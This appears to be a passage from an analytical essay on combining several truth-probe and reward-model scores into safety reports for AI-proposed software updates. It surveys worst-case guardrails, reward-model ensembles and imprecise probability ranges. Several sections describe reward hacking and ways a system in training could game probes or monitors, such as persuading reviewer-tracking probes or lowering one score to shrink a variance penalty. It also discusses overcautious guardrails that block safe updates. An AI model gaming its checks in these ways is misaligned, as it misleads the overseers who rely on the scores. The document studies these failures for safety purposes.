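Doctors face the same problem when they count a patient as positive if any one test is positive. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* gives the general formula, which multiplies the shares of healthy people that each test correctly clears to get the share cleared by all of them. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence* explains that this formula no longer applies when the tests' errors are correlated. For 20 probes that each have a 5% false alarm rate, the combined rate could be anywhere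 from 5%, if they all made the same mistakes, to 100%, if their false alarms never coincided.

*Use of multiple inflammatory marker tests in primary care* reports that a single blood marker gave false positives in 19.3% of the patients tested. Counting a rise in either of two markers as a positive result increased this to 32.5% and still missed 39% of the patients who had a disease.

Evidence can remove a bad probe from the plausible set. In the earlier calculation, three updates that proved safe were enough to remove the fourth candidate. But a company that follows the worst-case rule won't install those updates, so it may never find out that they were safe. In that case, the fourth candidate stays in the set and continues to block updates. To get the evidence, somebody has to pay for reviews or learn from others who installed the updates.

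Cohen and Hutter's solution is to give the agent a mentor, such as a human, who can act in its place. The agent is more likely to hand over a decision when the mentor might achieve much more than the agent can count on in the worst case. If the agent's hypotheses include both the true theory and an accurate description of the mentor, the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability of handing over a decision falls towards zero. This is a mathematical result about an ideal agent whose calculations are generally too large to carry out. Cohen and Hutter also cite a 2003 experiment in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

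A mentor of this kind doesn't have to recognise danger. Cohen and Hutter point out that we might trust people not to cause a complicated disaster by accident, even if we don't trust them to spot one in an AI system's plan. Engineers could choose which software updates to install based on their own understanding, and the results would provide labels. That is easier than finding a hidden flaw in an update proposed by an AI system. The labels won't help much, though, if the probes already agree on the updates that engineers understand.

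Overcaution is still an open problem. It comes first in the list of unanswered questions that Bengio gives in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*. Some simple theories may call harmless actions harmful and still fit any amount of data. Another question on the list is how to correct for errors in the estimated probabilities. These errors matter more for a worst-case rule than for an average, because one badly calibrated probe can determine the result. (Bengio also asks how to stop an agent from learning to exploit loopholes in the risk estimates.)

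### When waiting is dangerous too

So far, blocking an update has been the safe choice. But suppose the update is a security patch for a hole that attackers may already be using. They could get in through a bad patch or through the old version. Suppose a break-in is equally harmful either way, and the company wants to make it as unlikely as possible. The fourth candidate might be a probe that reacts to unfamiliar code, so it rates the patch as dangerous and the old version as safe.

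| Candidate | Weight | Risk if the company installs the patch | Risk if it waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.70 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Fourth | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Linear average | | 0.12 | 0.66 |

No candidate is the most cautious about both installing the patch and waiting. The fourth gives the highest risk for installing and the lowest for waiting, and the first does the reverse. A guardrail that checks only installation would block the patch because its worst-case risk is 0.70. The company would then face an average risk of 0.66 from waiting instead of 0.12 from installing.

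The natural fix is to apply the worst-case rule to both actions. The worst-case risk is 0.70 for installing and 0.80 for waiting, so the rule favours installing. But this result is fragile. If the risk of waiting were 0.65, 0.60 and 0.50 under the first three candidates, its worst case would fall to 0.65 and the rule would favour waiting, even though the average risk of waiting would still be 0.55, more than four times that of installing.

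*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* also compares action with inaction. Its guardrail estimates the log-odds of harm if the system releases an answer and if it abstains, and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by a set threshold or more. It uses a single estimate that approximates the average over all theories, whereas the 2024 rules search for the most cautious plausible theory. The caution comes from the choice of threshold. Installing the patch lowers the average log-odds of a break-in by about 2.6, so a guardrail of this kind would allow it.

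Replacing that average with a worst case would bring the veto back. Under the fourth candidate, installing the patch raises the risk by 0.65 compared with waiting, so a guardrail that uses the most pessimistic comparison would block it. The same test would also block waiting, which raises the risk by 0.77 under the first candidate. The company has to do one or the other, so somebody must decide which is the default. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues assume that abstaining is the conservative choice, and note that cases where abstaining is risky need a separate analysis.

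## When an AI system is trained to score well on the report

So far, the four candidates have scored an update written without regard to the scores. But an AI system could draft 100 versions of the update, and the company could install the one with the highest combined score. If a probe wrongly gives a high score to 1% of unsafe drafts and all 100 drafts are unsafe, the chance that at least one gets a high score is $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$, so a rare error can determine which draft the company installs. Training goes further, because it makes the system produce high-scoring drafts more often, whether they score well because they are good or because the probe is wrong.

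The damage depends on how the company combines the scores. Suppose a draft gets 0.999 from the first candidate and 0.30 from each of the others. Its logarithmic average is just above 0.90, which is enough for deployment at $L = 9$, so one over-generous candidate is enough under this method. The linear average is only 0.58, because a candidate with a weight of 0.4 can't add more than 0.4. But three over-generous candidates can raise the linear average far enough. If the first three all give 0.97 and the fourth gives 0.30, it is 0.903.

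The minimum is 0.30 for both drafts. It reaches 0.90 only if all four probes give a draft at least 0.90. If each probe wrongly passes 1% of unsafe drafts, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 100 unsafe drafts passes all four is about one in a million. If the probes always make the same mistakes, the chance is about 63%.

### Reward models that differ by random seed

The closest practical evidence comes from reward models. A reward model learns from human preferences to score a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to select answers or to train the language model. Past a certain point, optimising for the score often keeps raising it while the answers get worse. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking. A natural defence is to train several reward models and combine their scores.

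This analogy has an important limit, because truth candidates may track different things while the reward models in an ensemble usually approximate the same target. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes the simplest and most common kind of ensemble as one whose reward models differ only by random seed. Among truth candidates, one may track the true answer and another the answer that a model's instructions prescribe. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines that pair.

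Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) were the first to study reward-model ensembles for this purpose, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained five reward models on identical data with different seeds. They used a larger "gold" reward model, with 7 billion parameters, instead of human judges to supply the preference labels and later score the results. In some runs they also reversed 25% of the labels, to roughly match how often human annotators disagree. They compared the mean of the five scores, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

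In best-of-n selection, a language model writes $n$ answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. With up to 12,500 answers per question, all three rules raised the final gold score above that of a typical single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, selecting by the mean eventually led to overoptimisation, but selecting by the other two rules didn't.

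In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it until Coste and colleagues added a small penalty for drifting from the original language model. A single reward model needed a drift penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably worsened the results.

The advantage of the minimum and the variance penalty over the mean varied by setting. With noisy labels and reward models of 44 million parameters, answers selected by the mean beat those selected by single reward models 57.8% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the minimum and 58.2% for the variance penalty. In reinforcement learning with the smallest reward models, the mean was hardly better than a single model, winning 50.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for the minimum and 59.0% for the variance penalty.

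Coste and colleagues also found that, with noisy labels, the variance of the five reward models' scores grew about 2.5-fold during reinforcement learning when the language model trained on the mean, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. This fits the idea that training on the mean leads the language model to answers that some reward models overrate. Performance on held-out labels didn't show which reward models were vulnerable, since the one with the worst validation loss didn't overoptimise in best-of-n selection and some with better losses did.

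### Subtracting a multiple of the variance

With the candidates' weights, the variance-penalised average is

$$p_{\text{pen}} = \mu - \lambda \sum_i w_i (p_i - \mu)^2$$

where $\mu$ is the linear average and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For the software update, $\mu$ is 0.88 and the variance is 0.038, almost all of it from the fourth candidate. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a value that worked well for Coste and colleagues, the result is 0.861. An update that all four candidates rate at 0.88 keeps its 0.88, so this rule does distinguish agreement from disagreement, but only slightly at this setting.

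A value of $\lambda$ that suits reward scores may not suit probabilities, because the variance depends on the scale. With $\lambda = 2$, the update gets 0.80 if we work with probabilities, but 0.38 if we work with log-odds and convert the result back.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show how the three rules are related. They imagine an opponent who can shift weight towards the lower scores but pays a price for doing so. The worst result that the opponent can achieve is

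$$-\beta \ln \sum_i w_i\, e^{-p_i/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ sets the price. If shifting weight is very expensive, the formula gives the mean. If it is almost free, it gives the minimum. If the scores follow a bell curve, it gives exactly the variance-penalised average with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$. The four candidates don't resemble a bell curve, since three are close together and one is far away, so the two formulas diverge for the update.

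| $\beta$ | Equivalent $\lambda$ | Opponent formula | Variance-penalised average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.858 | 0.861 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| 0.02 | 25 | 0.35 | −0.07 |

The variance-penalised average is too lenient with the moderate penalty, and with the strong one it falls below the lowest candidate and even below zero. Hahami and colleagues point out that no reweighting of the members could justify a value below the lowest one. They still recommend the variance formula as the default for small ensembles, because a few scores give little information about the shape of a distribution. That advice suits ensembles of different seeds better than ensembles of rival hypotheses about which feature is the truth.

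A strong variance penalty can also raise the result when a candidate's score falls. With $\lambda = 10$, the update gets 0.500. If the first candidate's score fell from 0.97 to 0.90, the result would rise to 0.510, because the scores would be closer together. A system in training could thus gain by lowering one candidate's score for a draft without raising the others. Lowering a score never raises the mean or the minimum.

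### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion than Coste and colleagues. They used human preference labels for two of their three tasks and made their reward models more varied by pretraining five language models with different seeds, then turning each into five reward models, for 25 per task and size. All 25 had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time.

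Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs generally did better than ensembles whose members shared one. The table gives their results in best-of-n selection, which picked from 64 answers for summaries and 32 for an assistant's replies. The win rate is how often the selected answer scored higher than an ordinary one on a larger reward model.

| Task and size of the reward models | Single model | Mean | Mean minus standard deviation | Minimum |
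|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million parameters | 68.5% | 72.1% | 73.1% | 72.7% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 90.0% | 89.5% | 88.3% |
| Assistant, 220 million | 72.7% | 75.2% | 74.8% | 74.1% |
| Assistant, 3 billion | 77.9% | 81.6% | 79.7% | 79.2% |

The minimum beat the mean only on summarization, and only with the smallest reward models. With the largest, it was about two percentage points worse than the mean on both tasks. Eisenstein and colleagues judged it worse overall, and their reinforcement-learning results don't include it.

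None of the rules could help when all the members made the same error. In the assistant data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies contained lists. After reinforcement learning, about 50% of replies did, both for the ensemble and for three of its five members. Summaries from models trained for quality doubled in length, while those from models trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves answers so far from the labelled examples that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

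Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain mathematically why disagreement can't expose such errors. Suppose each of $J$ judges makes a shared error $c$ plus an independent error of its own, $u$. Then

$$\text{variance of the mean's error} = \text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\text{Var}(u)$$

If each judge's error combines a shared part and an independent part, each with variance 1, using five judges instead of one reduces the variance of the mean's error from 2 to 1.2, and no number of judges can bring it below 1. The expected disagreement among the five, measured as the average squared distance from their mean, is 0.8 whether or not they share any error. The scores alone can't distinguish a good answer from a worse one that every judge overrates by the same amount, whether the report uses their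 mean or their minimum.

The remaining error does more harm when the system searches over more answers. If the mean's errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected overstatement of the best-scoring answer among $K$ is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln K}$. This bound is $2.6\sigma$ for 32 answers and $4.3\sigma$ for 12,500.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a model is trained optimally on the mean of $n$ reward models, its true performance approaches what the average of all possible reward models would produce, including any bias they share. The gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The paper also finds that the harm from an error grows exponentially with the error's size and as developers weaken the drift penalty.

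### Does the minimum still beat the mean?

Recent work hasn't confirmed that the cautious rules generally work better, but researchers still use them. For example, *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) extends the minimum to a training method that needs no separate reward model.

The most direct recent comparison is by Afrin and Shihab. They used five judge models and had a small language model write 32 answers to each of 320 school mathematics problems with known answers. They set aside 120 problems for the final test and compared six rules on the same answers. The results with all five judges were as follows.

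| Rule | Problems where it selected a correct answer, out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 9 |
| A method that models hidden causes of shared error | 11 |
| Mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Variance-penalised mean | 13 |
| Weights chosen to minimise the variance of the error | 13 |

For 44 of the problems, at least one of the 32 answers was correct, but every rule failed to select a correct answer for most of these. The differences between the rules are too small to mean much, but using five judges instead of one improved results by 2.8 percentage points on average and reduced how much the selected answers' scores overstated their quality.

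This study is better evidence than the 2023 studies in one respect, because it used an exact answer key to judge quality instead of a larger reward model. But the model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, and the study tested selection among 32 answers rather than training. It gives no reason to prefer the minimum for its average results, but it can't rule out a benefit under heavier optimisation, where Coste and colleagues saw the clearest one.

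New labels may matter more than the rule for combining scores. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated the whole process four times, collecting new preferences on the latest model's answers in each round. Averaging the reward models from all rounds did not clearly improve on using only the latest one. Both the mean and the minimum improved with larger reward models, but training one reward model on all the preferences collected so far worked best. For truth probes, that would mean getting trusted labels on the drafts that a system produces after training, but those may be the drafts that people can't judge.

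### Probes as the reward

Some developers already train on probes. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses calibrated probes to grade a model's attempts to correct its own false statements. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which trains a model to write useful practice tasks, tries taking the minimum score across several probes to stop the model from overfitting to one probe's quirks. The probes read a frozen copy of the model, so the model can't raise its reward by changing its own activations, but it can still change the text that the frozen copy receives.

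*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* also found that accuracy and calibration don't guarantee a useful reward. The model learns almost nothing from a probe that gives almost the same score to every new task. Taking the minimum score is especially vulnerable to this. If the fourth candidate gave 0.30 to every draft because of unusual formatting, and the others always gave more, the reward would be 0.30 every time. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that uncorrelated errors and robustness to training mattered more than a monitor's accuracy before training.

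The differences between truth candidates could make the minimum more useful than it was for reward models. Suppose the first three candidates track what a reviewer would believe and the fourth is the direct reading. A draft that only persuades reviewers can then raise the linear average from 0.88 to 0.93 without changing the fourth score, so it can't raise the minimum above 0.30. This protection lasts only while the fourth probe tracks what the model takes to be true, and the guarantee for the worst-case rule doesn't establish that it will. If all four candidates track reviewers' beliefs, persuasion raises the minimum too.

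Training a system on a range requires turning the range into a single number. Rewarding the lower end is the same as using the minimum, while rewarding the upper end means that only the highest candidate's score counts. Penalising the width has the same weakness as penalising the variance, since the system can narrow the range by writing drafts that all the candidates misjudge in the same way. A narrow range would then be much weaker evidence that the candidates are right. Keeping the range out of training avoids this, unless people keep asking for new drafts until the range looks good, which is best-of-n selection by hand.

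## Reporting the range of probabilities

The range reported for the software update, 0.30 to 0.97, immediately shows that the candidates disagree, without settling which one is right. Neither average reveals that disagreement. But two numbers leave out a lot, and it is surprisingly hard to check whether a range is any good.

### A set of probabilities instead of one

On the standard Bayesian view, a rational person has a single degree of belief, or credence, in every claim they can consider. Defenders of imprecise credence instead represent the person's beliefs with a set of probability functions, each of which gives every claim a precise probability. In *Imprecise Probabilities*, Mahtani compares the set to a group of avatars with precise opinions. Whatever is true of all the avatars is true of the person. If the avatars disagree on a question, there may be no answer to what the person thinks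 about it.

Each of the four candidates for the update supplies one member of such a set. All four put the probability that the update is safe above 0.25, so that claim is settled. The question of whether the update is more likely to be safe than not has no answer, because the candidates disagree on it.

The full set of probabilities contains more information than its lowest and highest values. Suppose the candidates give a second update 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.20. Its range, 0.20 to 0.95, overlaps most of the first update's range, so someone who sees only the ranges can't tell that every candidate rates the first update as safer.

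A range also includes probabilities that no candidate gives. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, imagine a factory that makes two kinds of trick coin, one with a 1/4 chance of heads and the other with a 3/4 chance. It would be odd to describe one of these coins as having a chance between 1/4 and 3/4, since none of them does. Similarly, no candidate gives the update a probability between 0.30 and 0.90. The philosopher Isaac Levi would have kept the values in between. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* on imprecise probabilities, he regarded every weighted average of two conflicting functions as a possible resolution of the conflict. On that reading, 0.6 belongs in the range because someone who gave the fourth candidate a weight of just over a half would arrive at it.

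### Does a single number claim too much?

The main argument for imprecise credence comes from the philosopher James Joyce. Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, presents it with two coins. We know that the first is fair, but we know only that the second's chance of heads is between 0.05 and 0.95. Everyone agrees on a credence of 0.5 for the first coin. Joyce argues that the credence for the second should cover everything from 0.05 to 0.95, because a person who gives it 0.5 is "acting as if he has some reason to rule out" the other possible chances. In his view, the width of a range roughly indicates how specific the evidence is.

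A sharp Bayesian, who thinks that credences should be single numbers, can reply that 0.5 is an average over the second coin's possible chances, not a claim that its chance is 0.5. Our credences about the two coins respond differently to evidence. If we weight the second coin's possible chances evenly and see it land heads once, our credence in heads on the next toss rises to 0.635. For the fair coin, it stays at 0.5. A single probability function can therefore represent how little we know about a coin, even though the probability it gives to heads on the first toss doesn't.

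Joyce thinks nothing in the evidence supports the even weights. He accepts 0.5 if we know that the coin was drawn at random from a bag in which every biased coin has a partner with the opposite bias, because we then have evidence for the weights.

The linear average of 0.88 across the truth probes is only as reliable as its weights. If we can defend only that the fourth candidate's weight is between 0.03 and 0.3, with the other weights kept in proportion, the average could be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.93. That range is also an imprecise credence, but it is much narrower than the full range of 0.30 to 0.97. The full range is appropriate only if we can't rule out any weights, including a weight of 1 for the fourth candidate.

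(Some objections to imprecise credences concern the choices they lead to, which is where Elga, in *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, attacks them.)

### What the two ends leave out

The range 0.30 to 0.97 gives the lowest and highest of four probe scores, and it could easily be mistaken for a confidence interval. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Nobody has shown anything similar for this range. The range also doesn't depend on the weights, so it would be the same whether the fourth candidate's weight were 0.9 or 0.001.

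The right probability can also lie outside the range. If updates like this one are safe only 10% of the time, all four candidates are too optimistic. Adding the hypothesis that all the probes are irrelevant, which gives a 50% chance of safety, doesn't widen the range, because 50% is already inside it.

One poor probe can make the range nearly useless. If a fifth probe reacts to the length of the file name and gives the update 0.02, the range becomes 0.02 to 0.97. With many such probes, this happens on almost every question. If $n$ irrelevant probes give independent scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected width of their range is

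$$\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

which is 0.90 for 20 probes.

Adding a candidate can never narrow a range, so a team that searches harder for candidates will tend to report more uncertainty. Dropping one can narrow it a lot. Without the fourth candidate, the range is 0.90 to 0.97, even though nobody has learned anything new about the update. So whoever sets the cutoff for including candidates can turn an alarming report into a reassuring one, as they can under a worst-case rule.

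Ranges can also be slow to respond to evidence. Mahtani describes a coin we know nothing about, so our credence that it will land heads on the 25th toss is the whole range from 0 to 1. Even if the first 24 tosses all land heads, the coin's chance of heads could still be 0.0001, and the range does not change. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Rinard, in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, argues on similar grounds against adopting a range from 0 to 1 when we lack evidence, since this makes some learning impossible.

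The range for the update is less stuck, since the security scan that triples the odds of safety moves it from 0.30–0.97 to 0.56–0.99. But evidence about which candidate is right doesn't change the range until someone drops a candidate. If three updates with the same four scores turned out to be safe, the fourth candidate would have almost no weight, but the range for the next such update would still be 0.30–0.97.

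### Dilation

New evidence can even widen a range. Suppose a colleague who knows whether the update is safe writes the true description of it, "safe" or "unsafe", on the heads side of a fair coin and the false one on the tails side. We know the colleague did this, but we can't see which word is on which side. The colleague tosses the coin and it lands with "safe" facing up, so it has landed heads if and only if the update is safe.

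Before the toss, all four candidates put the probability of heads at 0.5. Take a candidate that gives the update a probability $p$ of being safe. The coin can show "safe" by landing heads when the update is safe, which has a probability of $0.5p$, or by landing tails when the update is unsafe, which has a probability of $0.5(1-p)$. So

$$P(\text{heads} \mid \text{"safe" faces up}) = \frac{0.5p}{0.5p + 0.5(1-p)} = p$$

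The probability of heads is now 0.97, 0.94, 0.90 or 0.30, depending on the candidate. This widening of a precise 0.5 into a range from 0.30 to 0.97 is called dilation.

This seems wrong because we know that the coin is fair, and the word "safe" doesn't seem to tell us how it landed. The range would also have widened if "unsafe" had faced up, putting the probability of heads between 0.03 and 0.70. We could avoid the result by moving our credence in the update's safety to 0.5, but that is no better, since we knew in advance that one of the two words would appear and neither seems a reason to settle on 0.5.

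Mahtani sets out two defences. The first is that the word often *is* evidence about the coin. If "You have won the lottery" faces up, we should be nearly certain that the coin landed tails, because the sentence is almost certainly false and the false sentence is on the tails side. For the update, "safe" is evidence for heads under the first three candidates and for tails under the fourth, so we have evidence but don't know which side it favours. A sharp Bayesian with the weights from the running example also moves, from 0.5 to 0.88.

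The second defence is that the imprecision existed before the toss. Our credence in heads was precise then, but our credence in heads *on the condition that* "safe" faces up already ranged from 0.30 to 0.97. The toss only made that conditional credence relevant.

These defences convince me that dilation isn't an arithmetic mistake, but it still causes a practical problem. Suppose a bet pays 1.2 on heads and loses 1 on tails. Before the toss, its expected value is 0.1. Someone who judges bets by their worst case would accept it then but refuse it after seeing either word, so they might prefer not to look.

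Something similar could happen without a painted coin. Suppose a nightly backup succeeds half the time, and the updated software reports the result correctly if the update is safe but reports the opposite if it isn't. When the software reports a success, the probability that the backup worked goes from 0.5 to a range of 0.30 to 0.97. So disagreement about one statement can spread to others on which the candidates used to agree.

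### Why no ordinary score rewards an honest range

There are good ways to score forecasts that give a single probability. One is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The Brier score is strictly proper, meaning that forecasters minimise their expected penalty only by reporting the probability they believe.

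Coverage, or how often a range contains the truth, is not enough to judge a range by. We could check coverage by collecting many updates with the range 0.30 to 0.97 and seeing whether the share that proved safe falls inside it. But the range from 0 to 1 contains every possible share, so a reporter who cares only about coverage should always give that range.

*Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2011) shows that a simple extension of the Brier score fails in the same way. This score uses the more favourable end of the range, so the penalty for a range from $l$ to $u$ is $(1-u)^2$ if the statement is true and $l^2$ if it is false. Our range gets 0.0009 if the update is safe and 0.09 if it isn't, while the range from 0 to 1 gets zero either way. Adding the width of the range to the penalty creates the opposite problem. Our range then gets 0.67 or 0.76,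 while a plain forecast of 0.5 gets 0.25 whatever happens, so nobody would report the range.

Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that no adjustment of this kind can work. Their theorem says that no score for ranges can meet all of these conditions:

- The score is a single real number that depends on the reported range and on what happens.
- It is continuous, so small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the score.
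- It is strictly proper, so a forecaster whose credence is a given range has reason to report that range and no other.

The theorem also assumes that the forecaster may choose any report that does at least as well as another whatever happens, and that a forecaster with a single probability maximises expected value.

Schoenfield's proof of a related result illustrates the difficulty. A forecast about a yes-no statement has two penalties, one if the statement is true and one if it is false, so we can plot it as a point on a graph. As a single-number forecast rises from 0 to 1, the first penalty falls and the second rises, and the points trace a continuous curve. A range is also a point on this graph. If both its penalties are worse than those of some single number, nobody should report the range. If both are better, nobody should report that single number. If the range's point lies on the curve,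 the range always gets the same score as some single number. This argument assumes that the penalties for ranges stay within the limits of those for single numbers.

Schoenfield concludes that a concern for accuracy can never require us to have an imprecise credence. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler agree, and prove that even if we give up strict propriety, any score that meets several other plausible conditions must score a range the same as some single number inside it. If that number is the midpoint, our range scores the same as 0.635, and the range from 0 to 1 scores the same as 0.5. They don't think this refutes imprecise credences, because the case for them doesn't rest on accuracy. A range describes the quality of the evidence, which can be poor because there is little of it or because experts contradict each other.

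### Ways round the theorem

Seidenfeld and colleagues themselves give up the single number. They score the two ends separately and rank forecasts lexicographically, as in a dictionary, so the score for the upper end only breaks ties in the score for the lower end. The penalty for a lower end $l$ is $(1-l)^2$ if the statement is true and $1 + l^2$ if it is false. If the probability of truth is $p$, the expected penalty is

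$$p(1-l)^2 + (1-p)(1+l^2) = 1 - 2pl + l^2$$

This is largest when $p$ is smallest, so a cautious forecaster whose credence runs from 0.30 to 0.97 uses $p = 0.30$. The penalty is then smallest at $l = 0.30$. A similar rule for the upper end gives 0.97. But the result no longer holds if the two penalties are added, because the range from 0 to 1 then gets a total penalty of 2 whatever happens, while a plain 0.5 gets 1.5.

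One can also keep the ordinary Brier score and ask which single-number forecasts a person would accept. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues show in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* that the answer depends on how the person compares forecasts. Their results apply to the four candidates as follows.

| The person accepts a forecast if | Acceptable forecasts for the update |
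|---|---|
| it is the best one under at least one candidate | 0.30, 0.90, 0.94 and 0.97 |
| no other forecast is better under every candidate | everything from 0.30 to 0.97 |
| it has the best worst case | 0.5 |

The top row recovers the whole set, including the gap. The bottom row produces a number that no candidate gives, and that number would be the same for any range that contains 0.5.

Konek (2023) argues in *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts* that we can often do without strict propriety. Developers who want to train a neural network to produce ranges need a smooth, single-number score, and forecasters already use such scores. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a forecasting hub in the United States collected predicted ranges for quantities such as case numbers. It scored each range by its width plus, if the range missed the true number, a penalty that grew with the size of the miss. From November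 2021, it used these scores to select and weight the ten best models of the previous 12 weeks.

That score suits case numbers better than yes-no statements. A statement's true value is 0 or 1, so it lies outside any range that includes neither. If the score penalizes each unit of a miss 20 times as heavily as a unit of width, our range gets 1.27 if the update is safe and 6.67 if it isn't, while the range from 0 to 1 always gets 1.

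Konek's own proposal scores a range by the bets it implies. A reporter who gives a range from 0.30 to 0.97 would pay up to 0.30 for a ticket that pays 1 if the update is safe, would sell that ticket for 0.97 or more, and would do neither at prices in between. The score adds up two kinds of error, accepting a losing bet and passing up a winning one, weighted as the evaluator chooses. A reporter who is too afraid of false claims will give ranges that are too wide, and Konek thinks it may be good for the score to push such a person towards narrower ones. Part of the theory rests on two unproved conjectures.

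Suppose tickets are available at every price between 0 and 1, and the evaluator chooses a score that counts losses $k$ times as heavily as missed gains. A reporter with a single probability then does best by dividing the odds by $k$ to get the lower end of the range and multiplying them by $k$ to get the upper end. With $k = 8.7$, someone who is sure that the right probability is 0.79 should report 0.30 to 0.97. The width of that range comes entirely from the score, not from any disagreement.

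Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, score a range by the decision it leads to. They assume that the cases come from several sources with different probabilities. For example, a company might get updates from several suppliers, whose shares of safe updates run from 30% to 97%. The company chooses the action with the best worst case according to the reported range. The score is that action's average loss on updates from the supplier for which the average is highest. No other report then scores better than the true range.

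Sometimes a single number works as well as a range. At $L = 9$, reporting only 0.30 leads to the same decision not to deploy as reporting 0.30 to 0.97. But Fröhlich and Williamson also prove that for any wrong report, the true range does better on at least one decision. The case for reporting a range is therefore stronger when the reporter doesn't know what people will use the report for.

They also define calibration for ranges by comparing the forecaster to an insurer, who should charge enough to cover the losses of people who follow the forecast. Suppose a company deploys at $L = 9$ because the forecast is a range of 0.95 to 0.99. That range implies an average gain of at least $0.95 - 0.05 \times 9 = 0.50$ per update, even from the worst supplier. If only 92% of that supplier's updates are safe, the average is 0.20, and the range was too optimistic. Good scores and good calibration go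 together for single probabilities, but the range forecast with the best score may underestimate the losses and so be poorly calibrated.

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, recover strict propriety by adding randomness. They first prove that if the forecaster knows nothing about how the decision maker will use the range, the only proper score is one that is the same for every report. Announcing in advance how the range will be used isn't enough, because if the decision maker will take the midpoint, the forecaster can report 0.635 and get the same score as for 0.30 to 0.97.

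In their solution, the decision maker announces only the probabilities of the possible weights, receives the report, and then draws the weights on the two ends at random. A forecaster who misstates either end will be wrong for nearly all the possible weights, so only the true range minimises the expected penalty. The method requires a decision in which every probability has its own best action, so it doesn't work for a choice between only two actions, such as deploying and not deploying.

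A probe has no incentives, so none of these methods can make it honest. They matter for the people who choose which probes to include, and for any system that learns to produce ranges. The methods also require known outcomes, which may not be available for questions that nobody can check.

### Vagueness and conflict

People treat a range of probabilities differently from its midpoint. Mahtani describes the best-known example, from Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 50 black balls and 100 that are red or yellow in unknown proportions. Offered £100 for correctly naming the colour of the next ball, people typically prefer to bet on black than on red. If they can instead name two colours and win if the ball is either one, they typically prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that black is more likely than red and the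 second implies the reverse. In each case, people choose the bet with a known probability (1/3 for black and 2/3 for "red or yellow").

Unlike the vagueness of Ellsberg's urn, the range for the update comes from a conflict between sources, and people react differently to conflict than to vagueness. In experiments published in 1999, Michael Smithson found that people generally preferred two sources that agreed on a vague estimate to two that gave precise but contradictory ones, even when the information was equivalent. People also considered the contradictory sources less credible. Laure Cabantous (2007) found a similar pattern among French actuaries, who set higher insurance premiums when the probability of a loss was uncertain, and even higher ones when the uncertainty came from disagreement between experts.

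If readers of probe reports react in the same way, the wording will matter. "The probability is between 0.30 and 0.97" sounds like a vague estimate that all the probes share. "Three probes give at least 0.90 and one gives 0.30" describes a conflict, and may lead readers to trust all four probes less. The second wording is still better, because it is accurate and because vagueness and conflict call for different responses. More precise measurements may reduce vagueness, but when probes conflict, someone has to find out why one disagrees.

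### A fuller report

The range and the weighted average miss different things, so it makes sense to report both and to name the candidate that disagrees. The format proposed below is not an established one. The third update in the table has the same four scores as the original, but with those of the first and fourth candidates swapped.

| Scores, in order of weight | Range | Weighted average | Dissenting candidate |
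|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.94, 0.90, 0.30 | 0.30 to 0.97 | 0.88 | Fourth (weight 0.1) |
| 0.88, 0.88, 0.88, 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | None |
| 0.30, 0.94, 0.90, 0.97 | 0.30 to 0.97 | 0.68 | First (weight 0.4) |

The range alone can't tell the first update from the third, just as the average can't tell it from the second.

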